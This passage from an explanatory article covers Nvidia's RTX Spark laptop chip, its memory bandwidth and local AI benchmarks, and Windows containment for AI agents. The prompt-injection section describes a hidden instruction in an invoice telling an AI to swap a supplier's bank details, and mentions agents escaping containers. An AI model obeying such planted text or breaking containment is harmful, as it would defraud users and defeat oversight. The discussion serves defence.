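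This requires the caches to be kept consistent. The CPU may have written a new position to its cache but not yet to main memory, where the GPU would find the old one. On some chips, the program has to prevent this by emptying the cache at the right moment. The GB10 prevents it in hardware. When one processor requests data, the chip checks whether the other holds a newer version. Nvidia calls this coherence. It saves time and removes a common source of programming errors.

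Mujtaba reports that users of a 128 GB machine can assign up to 111 GB of memory to the GPU from within Windows. The 90 GB scene would therefore fit, but only on the most expensive models. Laptops with 24 GB have the same architecture but too little memory for the scene.

Programs also have to be written to take advantage of the unified memory. Software written for separate graphics cards may keep copying data from one part of the memory to another until its developers change it. NVIDIA said in June that Adobe was preparing a new video pipeline for its editing program Premiere that would use the unified memory.

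### What does sharing the memory cost?

The main drawback is speed. Memory bandwidth depends on how many bits the chip can move at once and how often it moves them. The GB10's memory connection is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, wide and makes 8,533 million transfers a second in the DGX Spark. Multiplying 32 bytes by that rate gives the 273 GB/s that NVIDIA (2025) specifies.

Nvidia gave RTX Spark's memory bandwidth as 300 GB/s at the launch, according to TechSpot, although HotHardware and Android Authority used the older figure of 273 GB/s. Faster memory chips probably explain the difference. Nvidia's conference slides list support for 9,400 million transfers a second, which works out at 301 GB/s. A user in the Nvidia forum thread cited a report that the Asus ProArt P16 uses memory of that speed and the ProArt P14 slightly faster memory. Nvidia's current product page gives no bandwidth for either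 version of the N1X, so buyers would need to check the memory speed of the particular laptop.

Even 300 GB/s is less than half the 672 GB/s of a desktop RTX 5070, which has the same number of CUDA cores. The N1X's GPU also shares its bandwidth with the CPU, while the graphics card has its own memory. Reading 12 GB of data once takes the graphics card about 18 milliseconds and the N1X at least 40. HotHardware expected the lower bandwidth to hold the GPU back in many games. It also limits how quickly a language model can generate text.

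Graphics cards are faster because they use GDDR memory, which moves data very quickly but needs more power. LPDDR5X, which was developed for phones, uses less power and makes large capacities practical, which matters more in a thin laptop than in a desktop gaming PC.

The other drawback is that the memory is soldered, so owners cannot expand it. Sockets and long connections would make it harder to run a wide, fast memory bus reliably. Conventional gaming laptops often have sockets for main memory, though their GPU memory cannot be expanded either.

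### What does "1 petaflop" mean?

Nvidia advertises RTX Spark as a "1-petaflop superchip", meaning it can do a thousand trillion calculations a second. The figure applies only to a special kind of calculation, and for most AI models the theoretical maximum is about half that.

The calculations use FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. Four bits have only 16 combinations, which in Nvidia's version stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Many numbers in AI models are much smaller than these, so each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor. With a scale of 0.01, the chip stores 0.031 as 3 and reads it back as 0.030. It stores 0.047 as 4 and reads it back as 0.040, a much larger error.

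Many language models still work well despite such errors, and shorter numbers take up much less memory. A model with 120 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) needs 240 GB at 16 bits each. At four bits each, it needs about 60 GB plus the scale factors, and fits in a laptop with 128 GB of memory. The tensor cores can also do more calculations per second on shorter numbers. But the performance figure isn't directly comparable to the ratings of scientific supercomputers, which normally refer to 64-bit numbers.

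The remaining factor of two comes from sparsity. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a result, so a chip can save time by skipping those multiplications. Nvidia's tensor cores can do this if half the parameters in every small group are zero. They then finish in half the time, and Nvidia counts the skipped calculations as if the chip had done them.

Most models do not have zeros in the required pattern. A developer has to remove half of the parameters and usually train the model further to recover the lost accuracy. Without sparsity, the one-petaflop figure drops to about 500 teraflops.

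HWCooling said the GB10's figure likely includes sparsity. Nvidia's slides support this, because they label the rating of a single Blackwell Ultra data-centre GPU as "dense", meaning without sparsity, but leave the word out for the GB10. Nvidia also gives the desktop RTX 5070, which has the same number of CUDA cores, a very similar rating of 988 trillion operations a second with sparsity.

The smaller N1X has five-sixths of the GPU cores, so at the same clock speed it would reach about 830 teraflops with sparsity and 420 without. Both versions need a clock speed of around 2.5 GHz to reach their maximum, and HWCooling doubted that the GB10 could sustain that speed under load even at 140 watts. Nvidia's specification limits laptops to 80 watts for the CPU and GPU together.

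Memory bandwidth is another limit. At 500 teraflops and 300 GB/s, the GPU has to do nearly 1,700 calculations for every byte it reads to avoid waiting for data. Some AI work, such as reading a long document, reuses data that heavily, but writing an answer one token at a time reuses it far less.

### How does the design compare with its rivals?

Several other companies now sell laptop chips with a large GPU and a shared pool of memory. The table lists the top version of each rival chip. GPU core counts are not comparable between companies, because one Apple GPU core or AMD compute unit contains many arithmetic units, while Nvidia counts each arithmetic unit as a core.

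| Chip | CPU cores | GPU | Largest memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia N1X, larger version | 20 | 6,144 CUDA cores | 128 GB | About 300 GB/s |
| Nvidia N1X, smaller version | 18 | 5,120 CUDA cores | 64 GB | Not published |
| Apple M5 Pro | 18 | 20 cores | 64 GB | 307 GB/s |
| Apple M5 Max | 18 | 40 cores | 128 GB | 614 GB/s |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 16 | 40 compute units | 128 GB | 256 GB/s |
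| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme | 18 | Adreno X2-90 | Not confirmed | 228 GB/s |

The N1X has about the same memory bandwidth as Apple's M5 Pro and somewhat more than the AMD chip. AMD brought 128 GB of shared memory to Windows laptops before Nvidia did. Apple's M5 Max has the same memory capacity as the N1X but twice the bandwidth, because its memory connection is twice as wide.

Nvidia's advantage is its GPU and software. The N1X runs CUDA, the programming platform that developers use for much of their AI software, so a developer can test a program on the laptop and move it to Nvidia's data-centre chips with few changes. None of the rivals in the table can run CUDA programs directly.

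## How well does it run AI models without the cloud?

RTX Spark PCs run small and medium-sized AI models well, and the versions with 128 GB of memory can run some large ones at a comfortable speed. Nvidia's design processes long inputs several times as fast as AMD's rival chip but generates answers at about the same speed. Apple's M5 Max should generate answers roughly twice as fast as either. For most people, a cloud service costs less and gives access to much stronger models, so the best reasons to run AI on one of these PCs are privacy and software development.

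### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model works with units of text called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. If a lawyer asks a model to summarise a contract, the model first processes the prompt, which consists of the contract and the request, and then generates the summary one token at a time. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* measures the two stages separately because a machine can be fast at one and slow at the other.

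Prompt processing speed depends mainly on computing power. The whole contract is available from the start, so the GPU can work on hundreds or thousands of tokens together. It reads a set of parameters from memory once and applies them to all these tokens. Each parameter needs about two calculations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion calculations per prompt token.

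Nvidia reports that the DGX Spark processed a 2,048-token prompt at 10,257 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. That is about 164 teraflops, a third of the chip's theoretical maximum of roughly 500 without sparsity. Nvidia used its own software and four-bit format, and more general software is often much slower.

Token generation speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model generates them one at a time, and the GPU has to read the parameters from memory again for every token. It does only about two calculations with each parameter, so it spends most of its time waiting for the next ones.

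### How fast can it write?

A simple formula gives the upper limit for one answer at a time:

Tokens per second = memory bandwidth in GB/s ÷ gigabytes read per token

The examples below use a memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s for the DGX Spark and 300 GB/s for the N1X, which is close to the 301 GB/s in CPU-Monkey's database entry *NVIDIA N1X*.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. With 70 billion parameters at four bits each, it takes up 35 GB, so the N1X can generate at most 300 GB/s ÷ 35 GB, or about 8.6 tokens a second. The DGX Spark's limit is 7.8. HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* compared a DGX Spark with AMD and Apple desktops and reported six to seven tokens a second for Llama 3.1 70B, even after compression to three bits. HotHardware thought nobody would really enjoy using a model at that speed.

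Seven tokens a second is about as fast as most people read, but many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. At that speed, 3,000 tokens of reasoning take about seven minutes.

A mixture-of-experts model avoids much of this reading because it divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download, has about 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion per token. At a little over four bits per parameter, the model reads 2.7 GB for each token, which limits the N1X to 111 tokens a second and the DGX Spark to 101.

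Real speeds are lower. Nvidia measured 55 tokens a second for GPT-OSS-120B on the DGX Spark, just over half the limit. Some of the model's parameters are stored at 16 bits, so the chip has to read more than 2.7 GB per token, and the GPU loses time starting many small operations. Dense models come closer to their limits. For Qwen3 14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the chip reads about 8.3 GB per token in Nvidia's format, which limits the DGX Spark to 33 tokens a second. Nvidia measured 23.

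Software can also exceed the formula's limit, because that limit applies to passes through the model rather than to tokens. In multi-token prediction, which Nvidia helped add to the popular program llama.cpp, a small draft model predicts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If it accepts two on average, each reading of the parameters yields two tokens. Nvidia reports that this and other changes made a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model up to twice as fast, but it measured the gain on a GeForce RTX 5090, a far more powerful GPU. The gain also depends on the text, since routine computer code is easier to predict than unusual prose.

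### Which models fit?

The memory has to hold the parameters, Windows, any open programs and the context, which is all the input and output in the conversation so far. Llama 3.1 70B needs about 0.33 MB for each token of context, so a 32,000-token conversation, about the length of a short book, takes up nearly 11 GB.

The table sets aside 8 GB for Windows and other programs. This is a rough estimate, and a browser with many tabs could easily push usage above it. For the 128 GB machines, the table uses 111 GB, which Mujtaba reported as the most memory Windows can assign to the GPU. The model sizes are approximate and assume the common four-bit files, which average nearly five bits per parameter because they store some parts of the model at higher precision.

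| Memory | Left for model and context | Models that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | 16 GB | Gemma 4 12B (7 GB), Qwen3 14B (9 GB); GPT-OSS-20B (13 GB) with a short context |
| 32 GB | 24 GB | Gemma 4 26B (16 GB), Qwen3.8 27B (16.5 GB); Qwen3.6 35B (21 GB) with a short context |
| 64 GB | 56 GB | Llama 3.1 70B (43 GB) with up to about 32,000 tokens of context |
| 128 GB | Up to 111 GB | GPT-OSS-120B (65 GB); Llama 3.1 70B at eight bits (about 75 GB) |

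A mixture-of-experts model such as GPT-OSS-120B uses only a few of its experts at a time but needs memory for all of them, so GPT-OSS-120B does not fit in 64 GB. StorageReview, a site that tests business hardware, found Dell's 64 GB and 128 GB GB10 desktops equally fast until the 64 GB version ran out of its 58.8 GB of usable memory. Buyers who want to run a model of up to about 30 billion parameters gain no speed from the larger memory.

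The extra memory also helps little with very large dense models. A dense model that filled all 111 GB could generate at most 2.7 tokens a second on an N1X. In practice, the 128 GB versions are for running mixture-of-experts models or keeping several smaller models loaded at once.

Notebookcheck repeats the claim that a 128 GB machine can run a 120-billion-parameter model with up to a million tokens of context. Some models store their context compactly enough to make this possible, but processing that much text takes a long time. The DGX Spark processes short prompts with GPT-OSS-120B at about 1,800 tokens a second. A million tokens would take over nine minutes at that rate, and the rate falls as the context grows.

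### What have reviewers found on RTX Spark machines?

The October reviews praised the AI performance. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* covers the most powerful version of that laptop and concludes that the platform "impresses in local AI". Chiappetta (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, reported "class-leading GPU and AI performance", though at a premium price. A month later, TechRadar's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review* also praised the local AI but called the laptop a waste of money for anyone outside a niche of creative professionals who use a lot of AI tools.

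StorageReview measured how fast two RTX Spark desktops run Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model, in a common four-bit format. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) compares the results with those for a Dell GB10 desktop and a Corsair desktop with a separate Intel graphics card. The speeds are in output tokens per second.

| Machine | System | Prompt length | One request | Eight requests, total |
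|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C (Intel card) | Linux | 8,192 tokens | 19.8 | 35.4 |
| Asus ProArt GR1X (RTX Spark) | Windows | Not published | 13.1 | 40.0 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N (RTX Spark) | Windows | Not published | 13.0 | 39.8 |
| Dell Pro Precision, 64 GB (GB10) | Linux | 8,192 tokens | 11.0 | 35.3 |

The formula explains most of these results. The model takes up about 16.5 GB, which limits the N1X to 18 tokens a second, and the two RTX Spark desktops reached 72% of that. They were 19% faster than the Dell, although their memory is only about 10% faster. A shorter prompt could explain the rest of the difference, so the test is weak evidence that the N1X outperforms the GB10 by more than its faster memory accounts for.

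Corsair's machine costs $3,999.99 and was the fastest for one user. Its graphics card has 608 GB/s of bandwidth, twice as much as the N1X, but the machine was only about 50% faster. Intel's hardware or software seems to waste much of the extra bandwidth here.

With eight requests at once, the RTX Spark desktops moved ahead. The GPU can read each parameter once and use it for all eight answers, so computing power matters more. Their total output tripled to 40 tokens a second, but each request got only five. This would suit a small office or several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using programs and files) working in parallel.

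These are desktops, and a laptop has a lower power limit. That should affect prompt processing more than token generation, when the GPU uses less power because it is often waiting for memory. The DGX Spark drew only 53 watts from the wall while running GPT-OSS-120B, according to Addison's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo First Look*, so an N1X laptop could probably generate tokens from that model at nearly full speed. Processing a long prompt keeps the GPU much busier, so a thin laptop may have to slow down.

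### How does it compare with AMD?

The most detailed comparison uses the DGX Spark, an imperfect stand-in for an RTX Spark PC because it runs Linux and has slightly slower memory. Addison tested it for the research firm Signal65 against the Ryzen AI Halo, AMD's small desktop with the Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip and 128 GB of memory. The article is commissioned research and ends by endorsing AMD's strategy, so AMD probably paid for it.

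All speeds below are in tokens per second. Names ending in A3B or A4B belong to mixture-of-experts models that use about three or four billion parameters per token.

| Model | Writing: DGX Spark | Writing: AMD | Reading: DGX Spark | Reading: AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 29.3 | 28.3 | 1,946 | 570 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 50.1 | 53.3 | 2,762 | 1,113 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 11.9 | 13.0 | 806 | 274 |
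| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 66.9 | 63.6 | 2,270 | 1,273 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8 | 56.2 | 1,818 | 809 |

The two machines generate text at nearly the same speed, as their similar bandwidths suggest, but the DGX Spark processes prompts 1.8 to 3.4 times as fast. The figures are credible despite the sponsorship, because Nvidia's own results for GPT-OSS-120B on the DGX Spark are slightly lower than Addison's, and the table shows a serious weakness in AMD's chip.

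The AMD machine falls further behind the DGX Spark as prompts get longer. With Qwen3.6 27B, the DGX Spark took 10 seconds to read 8,000 tokens and the AMD machine took 29. At 128,000 tokens, the times were 3.9 minutes and 21.7 minutes. GPT-OSS-120B was faster on both machines, taking 2.1 minutes on the DGX Spark and 9.1 minutes on the AMD machine.

Such waits mostly occur at the start of a job, because software usually keeps the processed context in memory and reads only what is new. Addison also timed a typical later step for an agent, with 32,000 tokens already processed, 512 new ones to read and 128 to write. With GPT-OSS-120B, the DGX Spark took about 3.7 seconds and the AMD machine 4.3. A programmer who keeps loading large collections of code would often notice the difference between the machines, but someone chatting with a model hardly would.

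AMD's *Designed for the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a test that AMD designed and ran, in which an agent had to produce a presentation, a memo and charts from 302 files. This took 311.6 seconds on AMD's machine and 367.1 seconds on the DGX Spark, both running Linux. AMD argues that total time matters more than token speed because an agent also has to open files, recognise text in scans and search for relevant passages. This argument is reasonable, but seven of the test's eight stages ran on the CPU.

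One of those stages was embedding, which turns passages into lists of numbers so a program can search them by meaning. Embedding and choosing the relevant passages took 71.5 seconds on AMD's machine and 139.6 on the DGX Spark. That 68-second difference is larger than AMD's winning margin. A GPU can do embedding too, and in HotHardware's test the DGX Spark processed over 100 sentences a second, while the Ryzen AI Halo processed 13 to 44. HotHardware got similarly slow results from a Windows PC with an Nvidia RTX 5080 and suspected a bottleneck in Windows. If so, RTX Spark PCs may have the same problem, which the Linux-based DGX Spark avoids.

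The evidence on energy use is mixed. Addison measured 196 watts for the AMD machine running GPT-OSS-120B, nearly four times as much as for the DGX Spark. In its DGX Spark review, Tom's Hardware found that the two platforms used about the same energy per token when the context was empty, but that AMD's chip took twice as long and used twice as much energy at the longest contexts. The two reviews used different AMD machines, which may have had different power settings.

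### How does it compare with Apple?

Apple's faster chips are better at token generation. Kampman (2026), in *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio*, found that Apple's older M4 Max beat both the GB10 and AMD's chip at this stage. HotHardware got the same result with its Mac Studio, a small Apple desktop, whenever the model and its context fit in memory. But that machine had only 64 GB, and with Llama 3.1 70B at four bits and a 64,000-token prompt, it did not start answering within the test's five-minute limit.

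*NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Apple Silicon* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the current M5 Max's memory bandwidth as 614 GB/s. At that bandwidth, the formula gives a limit of 37 tokens a second with Qwen3.8 27B, about twice the N1X's limit. The M5 Pro should be about as fast as the N1X.

Prompt processing is harder to judge. The GB10 clearly had more computing power than the M4 generation, and Kampman cautioned that memory bandwidth "isn't everything". But Apple added circuits for AI calculations to the GPU cores of the M5, so results from older Macs probably understate what its current laptops can do.

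### Image generation

Image generators depend more on computing power than language models do. Most start from random noise and improve the whole picture over several steps. In each step, the GPU uses each parameter it reads for many parts of the picture, so memory bandwidth matters less.

HotHardware tested the image generators Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-schnell on the DGX Spark, the Ryzen AI Halo and the Mac Studio. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the three machines performed similarly, and even the slowest, AMD's Ryzen AI Halo, took only about three seconds per image. The gaps widened at 1,536 by 1,536. Tom's Hardware was more critical of AMD's chip in its DGX Spark review, finding it well short of the Spark's GB10 chip in generative work.

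An N1X laptop has the same GPU as the DGX Spark but less power, so it should generate images more slowly. Any of these machines is fast enough for occasional pictures, but the difference matters to people who generate hundreds of variants or make video.

### Is CUDA worth paying for?

CUDA is much more useful to people who develop AI software than to people who only run finished models. Researchers often publish new AI code for CUDA first. Someone with an Nvidia GPU can usually follow the published instructions, while someone with a Mac or an AMD chip may have to wait for another version or adapt the code.

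Tom's Hardware found ROCm, AMD's equivalent of CUDA, less mature and less stable, at least on Linux. It also said the Mac's lack of CUDA would be a "deal-breaker for some". Windows Central reports that Nvidia is eager to win over AI developers who had moved to the MacBook Pro, and CUDA is probably its strongest selling point.

Popular programs for running language models work on all three companies' chips, as does HotHardware's own test program. In Addison's tests, AMD matched Nvidia at token generation without CUDA. RTX Spark owners may also find that some CUDA tools have no Windows on Arm version, because developers have mostly used CUDA on x86 PCs and on Linux.

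Machines that run CUDA currently cost much more than AMD's. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) lists American prices on 28 November. The cheapest 128 GB machine with an AMD Ryzen AI Max chip, code-named Strix Halo, cost $3,499.99, while the cheapest with RTX Spark cost $5,999.99. The only GB10 machine in stock cost $7,901. Tom's Hardware recommended the GB10 over AMD's chip when an Asus version cost as little as $3,000, about the same as an AMD machine, so its verdict on value no longer applies.

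### Local or cloud?

A local model can work on medical records, legal files or unpublished code without sending them to another company. AMD, which sells hardware for this purpose, correctly notes that a local model also works without a network connection and has no charge per token. The computer's owner also controls which version of the model to use, whereas a cloud company can change or withdraw its models.

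Even when the model runs locally, privacy depends on the other software on the PC. A local agent with internet access can send a file elsewhere, so a buyer with strict privacy obligations would have to restrict what the agent may do.

The main argument for the cloud is that its models are better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not let customers download their strongest models, and many of the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) are too large for these PCs. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters and needs about 336 GB of memory at four bits per parameter. A weaker model may need several attempts at a task or make a mistake that costs more than the user saved on cloud tokens. Cloud models also finish long jobs faster and can be used from a cheap laptop.

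Many people will probably use both local and cloud models. Microsoft advertises that GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, can pass up to 20% of its workload to other models, including Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, running on Microsoft's RTX Spark desktop. By that figure, at least 80% of the work stays in the cloud.

### When would the hardware pay for itself?

The cheapest 128 GB RTX Spark machine costs $6,000. If it runs GPT-OSS-120B at the 57.8 tokens a second that Addison measured on the DGX Spark, it generates a million tokens in 4.8 hours. At 53 watts, that uses about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, which costs around 5 cents at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. For every million tokens, the owner saves the cloud price minus that 5 cents.

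Cloud prices vary by provider, so the table uses three assumed prices for a million output tokens from the same model.

| Assumed cloud price | Tokens to recover $6,000 | Running nonstop | Two hours of output a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6.3 billion | 3.5 years | 42 years |
| $5 | 1.2 billion | 8 months | 8 years |
| $10 | 0.6 billion | 4 months | 4 years |

The $1 row is probably the most realistic for a model of this size, because any cloud company can offer an open-weight model and a data centre can serve many customers each time it reads the parameters. The Asus desktop similarly tripled its output when it handled eight requests at once.

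Local AI compares better with the cloud when input tokens are counted, because cloud companies charge for them too and an agent often reads far more than it writes. If an agent reads ten tokens for each one it writes, and the cloud charges a fifth as much for input as for output, counting input triples the cloud bill but makes the local job only about a third longer. At $1 per million output tokens, the machine would then pay for itself after about a year and a half of nonstop use. Someone who needed a new PC anyway could also subtract the price of an ordinary one. If that were $2,000, all the payback times in the table would fall by a third.

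These estimates depend heavily on constant use. In its article, AMD puts the hardware cost of its presentation job at 1.3 cents on the Ryzen AI Halo and 1.8 cents on the DGX Spark, assuming that each machine runs nonstop for three years. At ten jobs a day, the hardware cost per job on the Ryzen AI Halo would be about 37 cents, 28 times as much.

Many people pay for cloud AI by subscription, and $6,000 would cover 25 years at $20 a month or two and a half years at $200. A heavy user paying $200 a month could therefore recover the cost within the life of the PC, but only by giving up the stronger cloud models entirely. If the local machine took over 20% of the work and the $200 bill fell in proportion, the user would save $40 a month and take twelve and a half years to recover the cost.

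## What may an AI agent do on these PCs?

An AI agent on an RTX Spark PC can open files, run programs and use the internet, within limits that the user, the app's developer or an employer sets. Windows can enforce many of these limits from outside the agent, using software that Microsoft released on 7 October 2026. The limits reduce the harm a misled agent can do, but they do not stop it from being misled.

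### What is an "AI computer"?

Huang did not define "AI computers" in January, but by the summer Nvidia and Microsoft were describing, in similar terms, a PC on which agents act for the user. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA RTX Spark brings local AI agents to Windows PCs* quotes Huang's pitch for RTX Spark: people had launched apps, clicked and typed for forty years, and now "you ask — and the PC does the work". Microsoft's *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026) calls the machines "purpose-built for the new wave of agents".

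Microsoft defined its earlier AI PC, the Copilot+ PC of 2024, by the speed of its NPU. It backed away from the Copilot+ branding campaign late that year, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). A PC built around AI agents depends much more on permissions. An NPU needs only the camera image to blur the background of a video call, but an agent is of little use without access to someone's files and programs.

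RTX Spark PCs fit both descriptions. Microsoft says they will have "powerful NPUs for local AI processing in addition to the GPU", which makes it more likely that the chip has an unlisted NPU. Microsoft doesn't give a speed for it.

An agent does not need an Nvidia chip. Microsoft's containment software also works on other Windows 11 PCs and has versions for Linux and macOS. RTX Spark adds a GPU with enough memory to run a fairly large model on the PC itself.

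### Where do the model and the agent run?

An agent consists of a language model and a program, often called a harness, that connects the model to the computer. The model only produces text. To read an invoice, it generates a request to open the file, in a format the harness can parse. The harness opens the file and passes the contents back to the model, which then generates its next request. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. Because every action goes through ordinary software, Windows can block an action without access to the model's reasoning.

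An agent's model can run on the PC's GPU or in the cloud, and some agents use both. According to *NVIDIA RTX Spark Windows 11 laptops launch on Friday, Oct. 16*, a copy of Nvidia's launch post, the company planned to release Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B, a local model for agents, the day before the laptops went on sale. It would take up about 45 GB in a common four-bit format, which is too much for the cheaper laptops.

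Nvidia also offers OpenShell, a program that runs agents under rules the user sets. It can send requests to a local model according to the user's privacy preferences, as Smith explains in *Nvidia and Microsoft partner to bring AI agents natively to Windows PCs*. NVIDIA's *Build Personal AI Agents on Windows PCs with New Tools* (2026) adds that OpenShell can obscure personal information.

The model's location does not determine what the agent may do. Whether it runs in the cloud or on the PC, a model can send the harness a request to delete or upload one of the PC's files.

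### Accounts and containers

Windows normally gives a program much the same access as the person who started it. An agent with that access could read every document in the user's account, including those unrelated to its task.

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) narrow this access by running code in a restricted environment. The developer writes a policy that sets which folders the code may read or change and whether it may use the network, clipboard or screen. A sample in Microsoft's June preview lets a small program read installed tools and write to temporary files, blocks outbound network connections, and limits the program to 30 seconds. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that the agent does not control the policy, so it cannot grant itself more access.

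Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main types of container. Process isolation is lighter and suits coding agents, which run many short programs. The agent can stay in the user's session while the code it generates runs in a container. Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows session and account, which isolates it from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard input. It suits long jobs that run while the user does something else. The first version supported only sessions without an interactive desktop, so agents that click through ordinary programs could not yet use it.

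Developers can put the whole agent in a container or only the code it generates. If the harness stays outside, its file operations may still have the user's full access. A product page's claim of MXC support is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent is contained.

Microsoft has a separate design for agents that click and type like a person. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the "agent workspace" used by Copilot Actions, an experimental feature of Microsoft's AI assistant. The workspace is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and the setting then applies to everyone who uses the PC. Each agent then gets its own account and can ask for access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos.

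For each agent, the user can always allow access to the six folders, decide every time or refuse. The choice applies to all six folders together and includes permission to change files. An agent can also use programs installed for all users and open folders that every account on the PC can open.

Some agents use connectors, small pieces of software that let them use a program's functions without clicking through its windows. Windows prompts the user for permission before an agent runs a connector in the workspace. In the version that Microsoft (2025) previewed, requests to connectors passed through a proxy that handled consent and auditing.

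Separate accounts also make it easier to work out afterwards who did what. In an isolated session, Windows attributes all activity to the agent's identity rather than the user's. When an agent runs in the user's own session, its activity is harder to distinguish from the user's, though Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says that the agent's processes can carry a tag. Microsoft also wants Windows to be able to verify an agent's actions against a log that reveals tampering, but this is a design principle and doesn't mean that every agent already has such a log.

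### Sorting a folder of invoices

Suppose the owner of a small firm has 200 invoices in one folder and wants an agent to sort them by supplier and list the totals in a spreadsheet. The agent runs entirely inside an MXC container and uses a local model that runs outside it. The app's developer has blocked the agent's internet access and requires the user's confirmation before the agent deletes anything.

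| Step | Permission that applies |
|---|---|
| The owner selects the invoice folder and describes the task | The app writes a policy that lets the agent read and change this folder but no other personal folder |
| The agent opens the invoices | Windows checks that the policy allows the agent to read them |
| The model finds each supplier, date and total | No internet permission, because the model is on the PC; a cloud model would need a connection and would receive the text |
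| The agent writes a short program to move the files, and runs it | The program runs in the same container, so it can change files only in the invoice folder |
| The agent tries to look up a supplier's address online | Windows blocks the connection; the agent can explain the problem or ask for permission, if the app supports this |
| The agent finds duplicates and tries to delete them | The policy allows it, so only the app's request for confirmation protects the files |
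| The agent creates the spreadsheet | Write access to the folder is enough |
| The owner asks it to enter the totals in an accounting program | The agent needs new permission to use that program |

Microsoft shows a similar job in a demonstration by Replit, which makes coding tools. In it, an agent builds a file-cleanup app using a folder the user has selected. In the agent workspace, the invoice job would probably give the agent more access than it needs, because the owner would have to allow changes to all six folders to let the agent sort one.

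The deletion step is the weakest point in the example. The agent needs permission to change the folder in order to sort it, and Windows cannot distinguish a useful change from a harmful one. A backup would protect the owner better here than a stricter container.

### Prompt injection

The main security risk is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in a file or web page as an instruction from its user. For example, a fraudster could send the firm an invoice containing, in white text on a white background, an instruction for any AI system reading the file to replace another supplier's bank details with the fraudster's. The owner would not see the instruction, but the harness would extract it with the rest of the text.

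This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the file's contents as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where the file begins and ends, and developers train models to ignore instructions inside it, but nothing in the model strictly separates instructions from data. Running the model locally does not solve this, because the malicious text arrives in the file.

Microsoft warns that an attack it calls cross-prompt injection could lead an agent to steal data or install malware. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* reported the warning when the agent workspace reached testers.

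Containers limit what happens after the agent has made the mistake. If the hidden text tells it to upload the firm's tax returns, the file rule keeps it from reading them and the network rule keeps it from sending anything. A separate session would also stop it from typing into the owner's banking window. NVIDIA's claim that MXC "ensures they can't access the full system" is about how much damage an injection can do, not whether it succeeds.

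The fraud with the bank details could still work, because the owner has allowed the agent to change documents in the invoice folder. A network rule that permits only one trusted service may still let files leak if the agent can post them there for an attacker to read. Confirmation requests help only if the user reads them, and many people would stop reading them after approving forty harmless file moves. Logs can help find the cause afterwards, but they do not reverse a payment.

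Microsoft also says that Defender, the security software in Windows, protects against prompt injection in real time. It is the only one of these protections that might stop an attack before the agent acts on it. Microsoft does not say what share of attacks Defender catches, and attackers can keep rewording their instructions, so relying on Defender alone would be unwise.

An agent could also break out of its container, and Microsoft acknowledges research showing that language models are getting better at this. It plans to address the risk with micro-VMs, small virtual machines that use the processor's hardware to separate the agent from the rest of Windows. These should be harder to escape than process isolation, where the agent shares a running copy of Windows with the user's other programs.

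### What was available in October 2026?

When the laptops went on sale, the basic containment software was finished, but several features that Microsoft and Nvidia promote alongside it were not.

| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| MXC on Windows 11 | Released on 7 October |
| MXC support in OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio and Nvidia's OpenShell | Available in October |
| MXC support in Anthropic's Claude Code, Hermes Agent, Manus and Perplexity | Announced in October as still to come |
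| Company-wide rules for MXC through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service | Promised "soon" in October |
| Copilot using local files and local models | Promised for "the coming months" in October |
| Micro-VM containers | Planned in June |
| Agent workspace and Copilot Actions | In preview for testers in December 2025 |

Someone who bought a laptop on the first day could therefore run a contained coding agent, but could not yet have Microsoft's Copilot sort invoices with a local model. *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, a copy of Microsoft's October announcement, describes the invoice sorting in the future tense and says Copilot will act only with the user's permission.

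MXC also moved from preview to release quickly. In June, Microsoft warned developers that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that some policies allowed too much, which it promised to fix before a wider release. On Windows, the preview could not yet exclude particular folders by name or filter network connections by address. Four months later, Microsoft declared MXC ready for general use.

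Microsoft made a firmer commitment about the agent workspace from the start. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says the workspace rests on recognised security boundaries that Microsoft will defend under its usual servicing rules. Microsoft therefore treats a way through one of these boundaries as a flaw to fix.

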